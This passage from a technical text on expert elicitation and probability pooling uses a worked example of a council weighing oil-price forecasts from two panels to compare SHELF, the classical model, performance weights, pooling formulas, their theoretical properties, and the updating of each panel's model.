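Experts agree on a distribution by the end of a successful SHELF meeting, but with IDEA or the classical model they agree only on a method, which may produce a distribution that none of them would defend. In an elicitation about a diagnostic test, Williams and colleagues found that averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights implied that the test might well detect the disease about 80% of the time or nearly 100% of the time, but probably not 90%. They could think of no plausible reason for that gap.

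An integrating system can work with either kind of agreement, since delegation doesn't require anyone to give up a private view. An advantage of agreeing on a method is that the experts can do so before anyone has seen the numbers. As with the choice of an owner, the council should therefore settle in advance the questions, the number of rounds, the weighting rule and the fallback for a failed meeting.

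A different advantage of agreeing on a distribution is that the group's members can explain it. If an auditor asks why the probability of high oil prices is 0.35, a SHELF group can give the reasons that its impartial observer would have found convincing. Users of the classical model can show which experts did well on ten other questions, which is a respectable answer but explains little about oil prices. Asking the experts for written reasons, as some users of IDEA do, would supply some of the missing explanation.

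### Evidence on performance weights

Many experts do badly on test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 had a calibration score above 0.05. Most studies still had one or two experts who scored above that level.

They then tested whether weighting experts by performance improves on equal weights. For each study, they calculated the weights from about 80% of the test questions and scored the combined distribution on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). Performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage was larger in studies whose best expert was very well calibrated.

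Performance weights had the advantage because their distributions were narrower, and so more informative, but they were somewhat less reliable. Their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A World Health Organization project on foodborne disease, in which 73 experts formed 112 overlapping panels, had a similar result. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information scores in 62% of the panels, while equal weights were slightly better calibrated. A council that needs a financial reserve to cover bad years might reasonably prefer the wider, better calibrated distribution.

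Critics object to how performance weights have been evaluated. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison of 45 studies for judging the weights with the same formula that had produced them, and on the same questions. Using separate questions to set and test the weights solves the second problem but not the first. Reanalyses by other researchers have been less favourable to performance weights. In Williams and colleagues' summary, Robert Clemen found that performance weights gave more informative but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights, and Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found that the two performed similarly.

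*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) avoids the circular measure by using the logarithmic score. It compares several ways of combining the distributions in the older set of 45 studies, predicting each test question from the others. A new method designed for a probabilistic version of Delphi almost certainly beat equal weights (probability 0.999), but was much less certain to have beaten the classical model (0.66).

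Part of the defence of performance weights is evidence that experts really differ. For each panel, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members 1,000 times. If good scores were just luck, the real panels would have resembled the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's average calibration was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions, whereas luck would produce two or three such cases. This is strong evidence of lasting differences between experts, at least on the questions asked.

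That qualification matters because test questions often share a cause. If an oil shock surprised everyone, a perfectly calibrated expert could miss the price, the growth rate and the import bill together, and the score would count three mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual score then overstates the evidence against every expert. In simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

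In one of Calleo's real cases, six experts answered 20 test questions for an elicitation on oil markets and economic growth. Because the questions overlapped, they contained about as much information as 11 independent ones, although other reasonable assumptions gave 8 to 14. The usual method put all the weight on one expert, while correcting for the overlap gave a second expert 16.5%.

The same overlap would change the council's decision in the example above. It amounts to dividing T by 1.83, which raises the three calibration scores to 0.92, 0.33 and 0.04. Expert 3 is still excluded, but the other two now have weights of about 52% and 48%. The probability of high oil prices rises from 0.27 to just under 0.35, which is above the threshold for setting up the fund.

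In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights forecast about as well as the usual ones or slightly worse, because the usual scores mostly penalised experts who deserved it. The choice of cut-off made more difference. Compared with equal weights, weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19%, while weights with the optimised cut-off ranged from 6% better to 1% worse. This suggests that concentrating the weight on one or two experts loses most of the benefit.

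Calleo also points out a problem with tests that split the questions at random. If related questions fall on both sides of the split, an expert who guessed right about their shared cause does well on both sides, and this looks like skill. The shuffling test probably has the same weakness. A test that kept related questions on the same side of the split would be fairer.

Evidence from regular forecasting is also mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared the two kinds of weights for forecasts of epidemic deaths in the United States. With one method of filling in missing forecasts, performance weights improved a combination of computer models but worsened a combination of human forecasts. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which studies surveys of inflation forecasters, uses equal weights as its benchmark because they are hard to beat. No forecaster in its sample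 took part every quarter, so any track record would have gaps.

Performance weights seem worth trying when the panel has a good set of test questions and at least one clearly well-calibrated member, but they can't make up for the lack of one. In *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, none of the Spanish experts was well calibrated. Cooke's figures for that panel show a calibration score of about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights.

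### SHELF against the classical model

Williams and colleagues made what they describe as the first direct comparison of SHELF and the classical model. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten test questions alone, then again as a group using SHELF. For the classical model, the researchers weighted the specialists on each question according to their answers to the other nine.

| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
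|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores for the whole distribution, and the classical model had the most accurate medians. With three experts and ten questions, these differences could easily be chance. The SHELF group also had a second attempt at every question, with facilitators in the room to explain what was meant. A second round of private estimates, as in IDEA, might have produced much of the same improvement, but the study didn't include one.

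Clearing up misunderstandings may have been particularly important. One expert's answers differed greatly from the others' on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages, but moved closer after the group discussion. The classical model used the original answers and gave this expert no weight, while the other two received 52% and 48%. Without those four questions, this expert would have had the largest weight, 45%. If the expert was confused about the scale, the weights reflected that confusion rather than knowledge of the disease.

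### Group pressure and shared evidence

A forceful member can pull a SHELF group towards one view, or the group can become overconfident. The SHELF distributions in the motor neurone study were narrower than the averages, which could reflect either learning or overconfidence. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* found that 14 of the health studies it reviewed averaged their experts' answers and only three sought consensus. Overconfidence was one of the reasons given for averaging. In one pilot study, the consensus answers were contradictory, giving a longer time for half the patients to heal than for 70% to heal. A facilitator should check for such contradictions before the meeting ends.

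Private estimates reduce the pressure to conform, but they don't stop experts from relying on the same evidence. Suppose both of the council's panels start from a probability of 0.2 for high oil prices and read the same shipping report, which is three times as likely to appear before a high-price year as before a low-price one. Each panel's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 0.43. If the mixed panel treats their conclusions as separate confirmations, it multiplies the odds by three again and reaches 9:4, or 0.69. The probability should stay at 0.43 because both panels used the same report.

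Averaging 0.43 and 0.43 avoids this mistake but can still make a large group look better informed than it is. Williams and colleagues cite a finding that experts' errors had correlations of 0.67 or higher in 93% of the elicitation studies examined. If ten equally good experts have errors with a correlation of 0.67, the typical error of their average is still 84% of a single expert's, compared with 32% if their errors were independent.

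Asking the experts to list their sources, as SHELF does, helps the facilitator notice when two arguments rest on the same report. A shared reading list does the same, though it may also make the experts' errors more alike. Two panels that rely on different evidence are more valuable to the council than a larger number of people who read the same oil forecasts.

### Test questions and cost

Good test questions are hard to find because they should come from the experts' field yet have answers the experts don't know. Past oil prices are unsuitable because panel members may remember them. Figures due for publication in the next few weeks, such as oil stocks or fuel imports, would work better, but they would tend to move together. In general, the quantities most relevant to the oil price are also the most likely to share its causes. Calleo recommends recording the region, period and type of quantity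 for each question, so that an analyst can estimate the overlap later.

The number of questions is also a compromise. Cooke uses ten by default and accepts that this reveals only large differences between experts. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, critics whom Williams and colleagues cite, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, more than any council could ask for.

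Most of the evidence also concerns quantities, such as a price or a number of cases, for which experts give quantiles. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* treats the probability of an event as a separate kind of judgement. The council would do better to ask for quantiles of next year's average oil price and calculate the probability of a high price from the resulting distribution. It could then change its definition of "high" without consulting the experts again.

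SHELF takes a lot of experts' time, because everyone gives their judgements twice and attends a meeting of several hours. The classical model lets experts work separately, but someone has to find the test questions. Cooke and colleagues say that study teams often spend more time agreeing on the best set of questions than producing candidates, and that finding a qualified analyst is even harder. IDEA can be cheaper if it is run remotely, which *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* recommends for conservation work with small budgets.

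The council can compare the expense with the value of better information. In the earlier example, it cost £0.5 million a year to ignore what the household-costs panel knew about shipping. That money would pay for many days of experts' time. The council can also save effort by looking at the private estimates first. If every expert's probability of high oil prices is above 0.3, any weighted average will be too, and the hardship fund is the better policy whichever weights the council uses.

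## Combining the panels' distributions by formula

If the panels have already reported their distributions, an analyst can combine them with a formula, called a pool, without bringing the experts together. The weighted averages used in IDEA and the classical model are one kind of pool. In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) describe ten pools and find that none is best for every purpose. They also warn that different formulas can give very different results.

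Suppose the food-production panel's forecast for next year's average oil price is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $70 and a standard deviation of $10. The household-costs panel's forecast is also normal, with a mean of $90 and a standard deviation of $15. The council gives the panels equal weight.

### Five ways to combine two forecasts

The linear pool averages the two curves' heights at every price x, using weights that add up to 1:

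p(x) = w₁ × p₁(x) + w₂ × p₂(x)

The pooled mean is $80. The pooled variance is the average of the panels' variances, (100 + 225) / 2 = 162.5, plus 10² = 100, because each panel's mean is $10 from the pooled mean. The total is 262.5, so the pooled standard deviation is about $16.2. This is larger than either panel's standard deviation because the linear pool adds the disagreement between the panels to the uncertainty within them.

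The logarithmic pool raises each curve to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to total one:

p(x) = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂

If both forecasts are normal, the combined forecast is also normal. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the weighted average of the panels' precisions, 0.5/100 + 0.5/225, which gives a standard deviation of $11.8. The mean is $76.2, closer to the food-production panel's forecast because that panel is more certain.

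The product of experts uses the logarithmic pool's formula with both powers set to 1. It has the same mean as the logarithmic pool, but its standard deviation is $8.3, which implies more certainty than either panel has.

Quantile averaging averages prices instead of probabilities. The panels' 95% quantiles are $86.4 and $114.7, so their average, the pooled 95% quantile, is about $100.6. Repeating this for every quantile gives a normal distribution with a mean of $80 and a standard deviation of $12.5.

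| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 90% | Probability above $85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-production panel | $70 | $10 | $54–$86 | 0.07 |
| Household-costs panel | $90 | $15 | $65–$115 | 0.63 |
| Linear pool | $80 | $16.2 | $56–$109 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | $76.2 | $11.8 | $57–$96 | 0.23 |
| Product of experts | $76.2 | $8.3 | $62–$90 | 0.14 |
| Quantile averaging | $80 | $12.5 | $59–$101 | 0.34 |

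If "high" means above $85, the choice of formula determines whether the council sets up the hardship fund. The fund is worthwhile if the probability of a high price is above 0.3, which it is under the linear pool and quantile averaging but not under the other two formulas. The formulas differ even more on extreme prices. The linear pool gives a price above $100 a probability of about 13%, while the product gives it 0.2%.

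For the panels' original probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the linear pool gives 0.40. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, which is a probability of about 0.38. The product multiplies the odds to get 0.375, a probability of 0.27. The fund is the better choice under both the linear and logarithmic pools.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* explains that the logarithmic pool gives zero probability to anything that any one expert considers impossible. If one panel's model happened to stop at $120, the pooled distribution would stop there too.

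The fifth approach is supra-Bayesian updating, in which the supra-Bayesian treats the panels' forecasts as evidence about the oil price. It starts with a distribution of its own (a prior) and asks how likely the panels would be to report these forecasts at each possible price:

P(price given reports) is proportional to P(reports given price) × P(price)

Koliander and colleagues explain that most early versions treated each panel's mean as a measurement with a normally distributed error, and assumed the correlation between the errors was known. Suppose the supra-Bayesian starts with no view about the oil price and takes each panel's standard deviation as the typical size of its error.

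| Correlation between the panels' errors | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $76.2 | $8.3 |
| 0.5 | $72.9 | $9.8 |
| 0.67 | $70.0 | $10.0 |
| 0.8 | $65.3 | $9.8 |

With independent errors, the result is the same as the product. At a correlation of about two-thirds, the supra-Bayesian result gives the household-costs panel no weight, and at 0.8 its mean is even below both forecasts. This can happen because, if the panels tend to err in the same direction and the household-costs panel tends to err by more, a household-costs forecast far above the other suggests that both are too high. Correlations this large are realistic, since most of the elicitation studies mentioned earlier had correlations of 0.67 or more.

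Supra-Bayesian updating is the most principled of the five approaches, but someone has to supply the prior and the correlation, and panels that disagree about oil may disagree about those too.

### Opinions and separate evidence

The logarithmic pool suits two opinions based on the same evidence, while the product suits two separate pieces of evidence. Razo and Cohen (2026) explain the difference in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* by asking what happens when a second forecast adds nothing. If both panels report a 0.2 probability of high prices, the logarithmic pool stays at 0.2, while the product falls to 0.06. The lower figure makes sense only if each panel has its own reasons to doubt that prices will be high. But if the second panel knows nothing and reports 0.5, the product correctly stays at 0.2, while the logarithmic pool rises to 0.33.

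The council's panels probably follow much of the same news, so multiplying their distributions would make them look better informed than they are. Goudie and colleagues call this arguably the least intuitive option because its result is so concentrated. Razo and Cohen note that multiplying two forecasts generally counts any shared prior twice.

If the panels' evidence partly overlaps, an analyst can choose weights that count each piece once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a result by Babichenko and Garber for this case. Suppose three panels start from even odds, and each sees two of three independent reports, with a different pair for each panel. If every report doubles the odds of high oil prices, each panel's odds are 4:1, a probability of 0.80. All three reports together justify 8:1, or 0.89. A logarithmic pool with a weight of 1/2 for each panel gives odds of √4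 × √4 × √4 = 8, or 8:1. The weights add up to 1.5, but each report counts once because two panels saw it and each has half weight. Weights of 1/3, which add up to 1, would leave the pooled probability at 0.80.

To use this method, the analyst has to know who has seen which report. A list of each panel's sources, as in SHELF, would help.

### What a pool should leave unchanged

Much of the theory of pooling concerns whether the order of two steps matters. A pool has the marginalisation property if the analyst gets the same probability for an event by pooling the panels' full distributions or by pooling only their probabilities for that event. The linear pool has this property, but the logarithmic pool doesn't:

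| | Below $80 | $80 to $120 | Above $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-production panel | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Household-costs panel | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The logarithmic pool gives a price above $120 a probability of 0.44. If the analyst merges the two lower ranges before pooling, that probability falls to 0.38. The council's probability of high prices therefore depends on how finely it divides the lower prices, and it should settle those ranges before anyone pools.

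Not everyone thinks marginalisation is desirable. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) gives a joke example in which a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. One professor is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, so the man would reasonably give that professor no weight on either question. If he saw only their probabilities that Nixon lives in New Jersey, 0.85 and 0.9, he would have no reason to prefer either professor. A panel's full distribution can contain evidence about its reliability, and a pool with the marginalisation property ignores that evidence once the weights are fixed.

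A pool is externally Bayesian if pooling and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling, for any new evidence that every panel sees and interprets in the same way. Suppose both panels see the earlier shipping report, which triples the odds of high oil prices. An externally Bayesian pool gives the same final odds whether the odds are tripled before or after pooling.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
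|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With the linear pool, a panel could gain influence by arguing about when to pool. The food-production panel, which expects low prices, would want to wait for the report before pooling. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, credit the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with illustrating this problem in 1968. They also mention that external Bayesianity saves the group from having to meet again when new data arrive.

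A third requirement, independence preservation, is that if every panel considers two events independent, they should stay independent in the pooled distribution. For example, if both panels think that high oil prices are unrelated to a harsh winter, the pooled probability of high oil prices should be the same whether or not the winter is harsh.

| | High oil prices | Harsh winter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
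| Food-production panel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Household-costs panel | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

If the events were still independent in the average, the probability of both would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The linear pool gives 0.24, which implies a link between the events that neither panel believes in. The logarithmic pool gives 0.38 to high oil prices, 0.50 to a harsh winter and 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.19 to both, so it preserves independence here.

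### Why no ordinary pool has all three properties

Marginalisation almost determines the formula. Suppose the pooled probability of an event depends only on the panels' probabilities for it. If two events can't both happen, the pooled probability that one of them happens must equal the sum of their separate pooled probabilities. So the formula has to turn sums into sums, and the only formulas that do this and always give probabilities between 0 and 1 are weighted averages. (The argument needs at least three possible outcomes. With only "high" and "low", there is nothing to merge.)

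But weighted averages lose independence. If one panel has weight w and the other 1 − w, and each panel considers the two events unrelated, the pooled probability of both events exceeds the product of their pooled probabilities by

w × (1 − w) × (gap on oil) × (gap on winter)

With the figures above, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. It is zero for every pair of forecasts only if one panel has all the weight. Koliander and colleagues prove that one panel must also have all the weight if the council wants both marginalisation and external Bayesianity.

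Without the marginalisation requirement, the panels can use the logarithmic pool. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that this is the only externally Bayesian pool under certain technical conditions. One condition is that, apart from the final rescaling, the pooled probability of each outcome depends only on the panels' probabilities for that outcome. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, by Genest, McConway and Schervish, later extended the result to all externally Bayesian pools.

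However, the logarithmic pool doesn't always preserve independence that the panels agree on. It keeps two variables independent if they make up the whole model, but it may not preserve independence between more complicated events, or between two variables when a third depends on both.

| Rule | Marginalisation | External Bayesianity | Independence preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | No | No |
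| Logarithmic pool | No | Yes | In some cases |
| Product of experts | No | No | In some cases |
| Quantile averaging | No | No | Doesn't give a joint distribution |
| One panel's distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pooling theorists call the last rule a dictatorship. It satisfies ten of the twelve requirements that Koliander and colleagues list, which they take as a warning that a pool can satisfy many requirements without being useful. But an integrating system uses this same rule when it gives the oil price a single owner. Nobody then has to worry about whether to pool before or after merging outcomes, or before or after the shipping report. This is an advantage of delegation, but it is not evidence that the owner's forecast is accurate.

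The remaining choice depends on what the council expects to do with the distribution. Statisticians are still trying to narrow the options. The most recent attempt, *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026), uses optimisation to choose among them.

### Lost independence in a linked model

If high oil prices and a harsh winter together would cost the council an extra £50 million, the expected extra cost is £12 million when the probability of both is 0.24 and £10 million when it is 0.20. The £2 million difference comes only from averaging.

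The link would be justified if one panel were right about both questions and the council didn't know which. Each weight in the linear pool could then be naturally interpreted, as Koliander and colleagues note, as the probability that a panel's model is right. A harsh winter would be evidence for the household-costs panel, and the probability of high oil prices would rise from 0.40 to 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.48. But a panel that is right about the weather isn't necessarily right about oil, and if the two skills are unrelated, 0.20 is a better figure than 0.24 for the probability of both a harsh winter and high oil prices.

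Kyburg and Pittarelli show how the extra link can lose money. A coin's chance of heads, p, is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and its tosses are independent. An agent averages the joint distributions for p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. This gives two heads a probability of 0.13, and heads followed by tails 0.17. The agent then considers it fair to pay $13 for a ticket worth $100 on two heads, and to sell for $25.50 a ticket worth $150 on heads followed by tails. A gambler who takes the other side of both deals gains, on average,

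150p − 250p² − 12.5

dollars. This is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 but positive everywhere between them, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3. The agent's prices are coherent, so the gambler has no guaranteed profit on any one pair of tosses. The agent loses in the long run because p may lie between the two values, and an average of the two joint distributions doesn't allow for this properly.

The linear pool is easier to defend if the panels disagree about only one shared variable and every part of the model uses fixed conditional distributions. Pooling the variable then gives the same probabilities and expected values as running the whole model once with each panel's distribution and averaging the results. In the earlier table of council spending, the expected total without the fund was 7 + 20q, where q is the probability of high oil prices. It is £11 million in a run with 0.2 and £19 million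 in a run with 0.6. The average is £15 million, which is also what the model gives with the pooled value of 0.4. The two methods agree because each oil price contributes its probability multiplied by an amount that doesn't change. (The variance of the total is different, because the gap between the runs adds to it.)

A council can therefore explain a linear pool to an auditor as the average of two complete runs. The logarithmic pool, which gives 0.38 and an expected total of £14.6 million, has no such explanation. It also gives different results depending on whether it is applied to the model's inputs or its outputs. The probability of dear food is 0.40 in one run and 0.60 in the other, which pool to 0.50, but running the model with the pooled input of 0.38 gives 0.49.

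With two shared variables, the council has to choose between averaging complete runs, which implies a probability of 0.24 for high oil prices and a harsh winter together, and pooling oil and weather separately, which gives 0.20. If the panels drew the network without an arrow between oil and weather, they should pool the two separately, and the result will no longer equal the average of the runs.

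### Pooling a whole network

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, considered people who agree on a Bayesian network's arrows but not its probabilities. They found that even when the shared network is sparse, the linearly pooled distribution generally needs an arrow between every pair of variables.

An obvious remedy is to pool each table in the network separately, but Pennock and Wellman show that the result can then depend on which way the arrows point. In their example, two agents have an arrow from A to B:

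| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of B if A happens | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability of B if A doesn't happen | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The averaged tables give A and B together a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If both agents reverse the arrow without changing their beliefs, averaging the new tables gives 0.33. Averaging their joint distributions gives 0.36. Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule that works table by table, preserves unanimous views and depends only on the joint distributions must adopt one agent's beliefs.

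The logarithmic pool does better because it preserves any agreement among the panels that a variable is unrelated to the rest of the network once its immediate neighbours are known. In the council's first network, where oil affects both food and bills, the two therefore stay unrelated at any given oil price.

Logarithmic pooling can fail when two unrelated variables affect a third. Suppose both panels consider high oil prices and a harsh winter unrelated, each with a probability of 0.5, so that both occur together with a probability of 0.25. The panels agree about food prices except when both occur, when one puts the probability of high food prices at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. The logarithmic pool multiplies the weight of this combination by √(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, and after rescaling its probability is 0.17. The pool has made the worst combination less likely because the panels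 disagree about its consequences. A council planning for emergencies would want to avoid this. In an integrating system, it can do so by having one panel supply the probability table for food prices for everyone, since the multiplier is then 1.

Faria and Smith offer a solution for groups that disagree about several tables. The group first agrees on the network, then applies the logarithmic pool to each conditional distribution separately. This preserves the agreed independencies and lets the weights vary by variable. For example, the food-production panel could have more weight on how food prices respond to oil and less on the oil price itself. The weights can also depend on the values of variables earlier in the network, so one panel could have more weight in a harsh winter.

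This method breaks Pennock and Wellman's rule, since its result can depend on the direction of the arrows. Faria and Smith think the case for pooling the joint distribution as a whole is weak, because people know more about some variables than others. That seems right for expert panels, and the order of events often determines the direction of the arrows anyway.

Faria and Smith's weaker version of external Bayesianity applies to each conditional distribution, and only for evidence that leaves the network's structure intact. A survey of how food prices respond to oil prices is evidence of this kind, because it concerns one variable and its cause. A figure for total household spending would change the structure, because it depends on both food and bills. Someone who knew the total was high and then learned that food was cheap would infer that bills were high, even if they already knew the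 oil price.

The network must also have an arrow between any two variables that affect the same third variable, so the council would add one between oil and weather. The group's members must work backwards from the last variable to the first if the whole network is to give the same answer whether they pool before or after new evidence.

None of this helps if the panels disagree about the arrows themselves. Voting on each arrow can produce a loop:

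| | Wages affect food prices | Food prices affect the cost of living | The cost of living affects wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Panel 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Panel 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority vote produces a loop even though no panel's own network contains one. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, restate a theorem that with three or more variables, no voting rule can accept every loop-free network, always produce a loop-free result, decide each arrow only from the votes on that arrow, and avoid copying one expert. They stop deciding each arrow only from its own votes, and instead consider the arrows in a fixed order and leave out any that would complete a loop. The council's panels could also settle the arrows by discussion.

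### How well calibrated pooled forecasts are

The linear pool of several well-calibrated forecasts is usually too uncertain. In the earlier shipping example, both panels are perfectly calibrated, but their average probability of high prices is 0.5 in disrupted years, when prices are high 60% of the time, and 0.3 in other years, when prices are high 20% of the time. The average is too close to the middle in both cases. The logarithmic pool gives 0.50 and 0.29, which is hardly better.

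Experts are often overconfident, and the linear pool's extra width may compensate for this. This probably explains why equal weights were better calibrated than performance weights in Cooke's collection of studies, where most experts did badly on the test questions.

Quantile averaging gives narrower ranges, but the evidence on their calibration is mixed. *CALQA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some research has found averaged quantiles overconfident, while averaged ranges in the M4 forecasting competition were mostly too wide. In the paper's own tests on electricity prices, quantile-averaged ranges meant to contain 80% of hourly prices contained 81% to 82%.

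The hourly ranges were well calibrated individually, but all 24 prices stayed within their ranges on only 30% to 33% of days. A council that needs oil to stay affordable in every month of the year has the same problem, and should ask for a distribution of the year's highest monthly price instead of relying on twelve separate ranges.

The largest recent comparison of the two kinds of averaging comes from epidemic forecasting. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams between April 2020 and April 2024 (*Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, 2025). One combined forecast, COVIDhub-Ens, was a weighted average of the teams' quantiles. Another, JHUAPL-SLPEns, was a linear pool, which averaged their probability distributions. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) uses forecasts of hospital admissions one and four weeks ahead to compare both with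 a newer method that learns as results come in. The newer method ranked about as well as the two older ones or better over a wide range of settings.

The comparison also includes a method of averaging quantiles that can put them in the wrong order, such as a 90% quantile lower than the 80% one. A council that averages quantiles should keep each team's weight the same at every quantile, which prevents this.

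The hub's results are only indirect evidence for oil. Forecasters of weekly deaths or admissions soon learn how they did, so a method can keep correcting their ranges. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* does this for 15 teams' forecasts for 50 states, or 750 series for each number of weeks ahead. An annual oil price gives only one result a year, so the council couldn't learn a correction from it and would have to rely on what it knows about the panels' past overconfidence.

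### Whether anyone holds the pooled belief

The food-production panel puts the probability of high oil prices at 0.2 and the household-costs panel puts it at 0.6, so averaging them gives 0.4, which neither panel believes. If the council paid £40 for a ticket worth £100 in a high-price year, the food-production panel would think it had overpaid by £20. If it sold the ticket for £40, the household-costs panel would think it had undercharged by £20. Elkin argues in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* that a good way of combining opinions should prevent groups from trading at prices their members regret, and finds that linear pooling doesn't. A council could avoid such trades by buying only at £20 or less and selling only at £60 or more, but it couldn't use those limits to decide whether to set up the hardship fund.

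One reply is that a pooled probability can be a belief somebody ought to hold. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) represents linear pooling as a Bayesian update on other people's opinions. Under certain assumptions, the weights measure how well each person's opinion tracks the truth. On this view, a member of the food-production panel should believe 0.4 after learning that an equally reliable panel says 0.6. This depends on those assumptions, and the supra-Bayesian calculation above shows how much the answer can change if the panels' errors are correlated.

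Another reply is that nobody believes everything in an integrating system anyway. This is a good answer to the complaint that the whole distribution belongs to no one, but it is less convincing for a single pooled number. A panel that owns part of the model can defend every probability in that part, whereas the council can defend only the method and weights that produced the pooled 0.4.

If the pooled distribution isn't anyone's belief, it is also less clear why it should behave like one. External Bayesianity requires a group to learn as a single person would, and a group that only wants a fair compromise might not need that. The council still needs a coherent system, which it can get with any of these pools if it fixes the order of the steps and uses the result everywhere.

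Some philosophers would keep all the panels' distributions and every weighted average of them, instead of choosing one. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* shows that keeping the whole set commutes with more kinds of learning than any pool that produces a single distribution. But the averages bring back the problem of lost independence. In the oil and weather example, the set would include the joint distribution that gives both events a probability of 0.24. Kyburg and Pittarelli therefore prefer to leave out the averages, so that the set contains only distributions that respect what the panels agree on.

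## Putting the agreed distribution into each panel's model

Suppose the council has settled on a probability of 0.4 for high oil prices, whether it came from an owner, a workshop or a pool. The food-production panel's model still contains 0.2. Goudie and colleagues' marginal replacement changes that figure and leaves the rest of the model alone. If x is the oil price and y is the price of food, the panel's joint distribution becomes

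p(x) × p₁(y given x)

where p(x) is the common distribution and p₁(y given x) is the panel's own conditional distribution.

| | Dear food, before | Cheap food, before | Dear food, after | Cheap food, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil high | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Oil low | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The panel still gives expensive food a probability of 0.8 if oil is high and 0.3 if it is low, but its overall probability of expensive food rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

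Many other tables also give high oil prices a probability of 0.4. Marginal replacement produces the one closest to the panel's original table, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a new distribution q and an original distribution p, this is

D(q, p) = the sum over all outcomes of q × ln(q / p)

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Goudie and colleagues prove the result by splitting the divergence into two parts. One compares the old and new distributions for oil, and the council fixed its value when it chose 0.4:

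0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) = 0.105

The other is the average divergence between the old and new conditional distributions. It can't be negative, and it is zero if the conditional distributions stay the same. If an analyst also lowered the panel's 0.8 to 0.7, for example, the total would rise to 0.116. The same table is the closest if p and q swap places in the formula. The closest table changes the panel's model the least, but the new model may still be inaccurate.

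Ordinary conditioning is a special case of marginal replacement. If the council learned that oil prices would be high, p(x) would be 1 for a high price, and the panel's probability of expensive food would become 0.8. Marginal replacement also covers news that changes a probability without making anything certain. Philosophers call this rule Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey.

### Reweighting existing runs

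A panel with a large simulation may be able to reuse its old runs. Suppose the food-production panel has 1,000 runs, 200 with high oil prices and 800 with low ones. Local farms lose an average of £10 million in the high-price runs and £2 million in the others, so the panel forecasts an average loss of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = £3.6 million.

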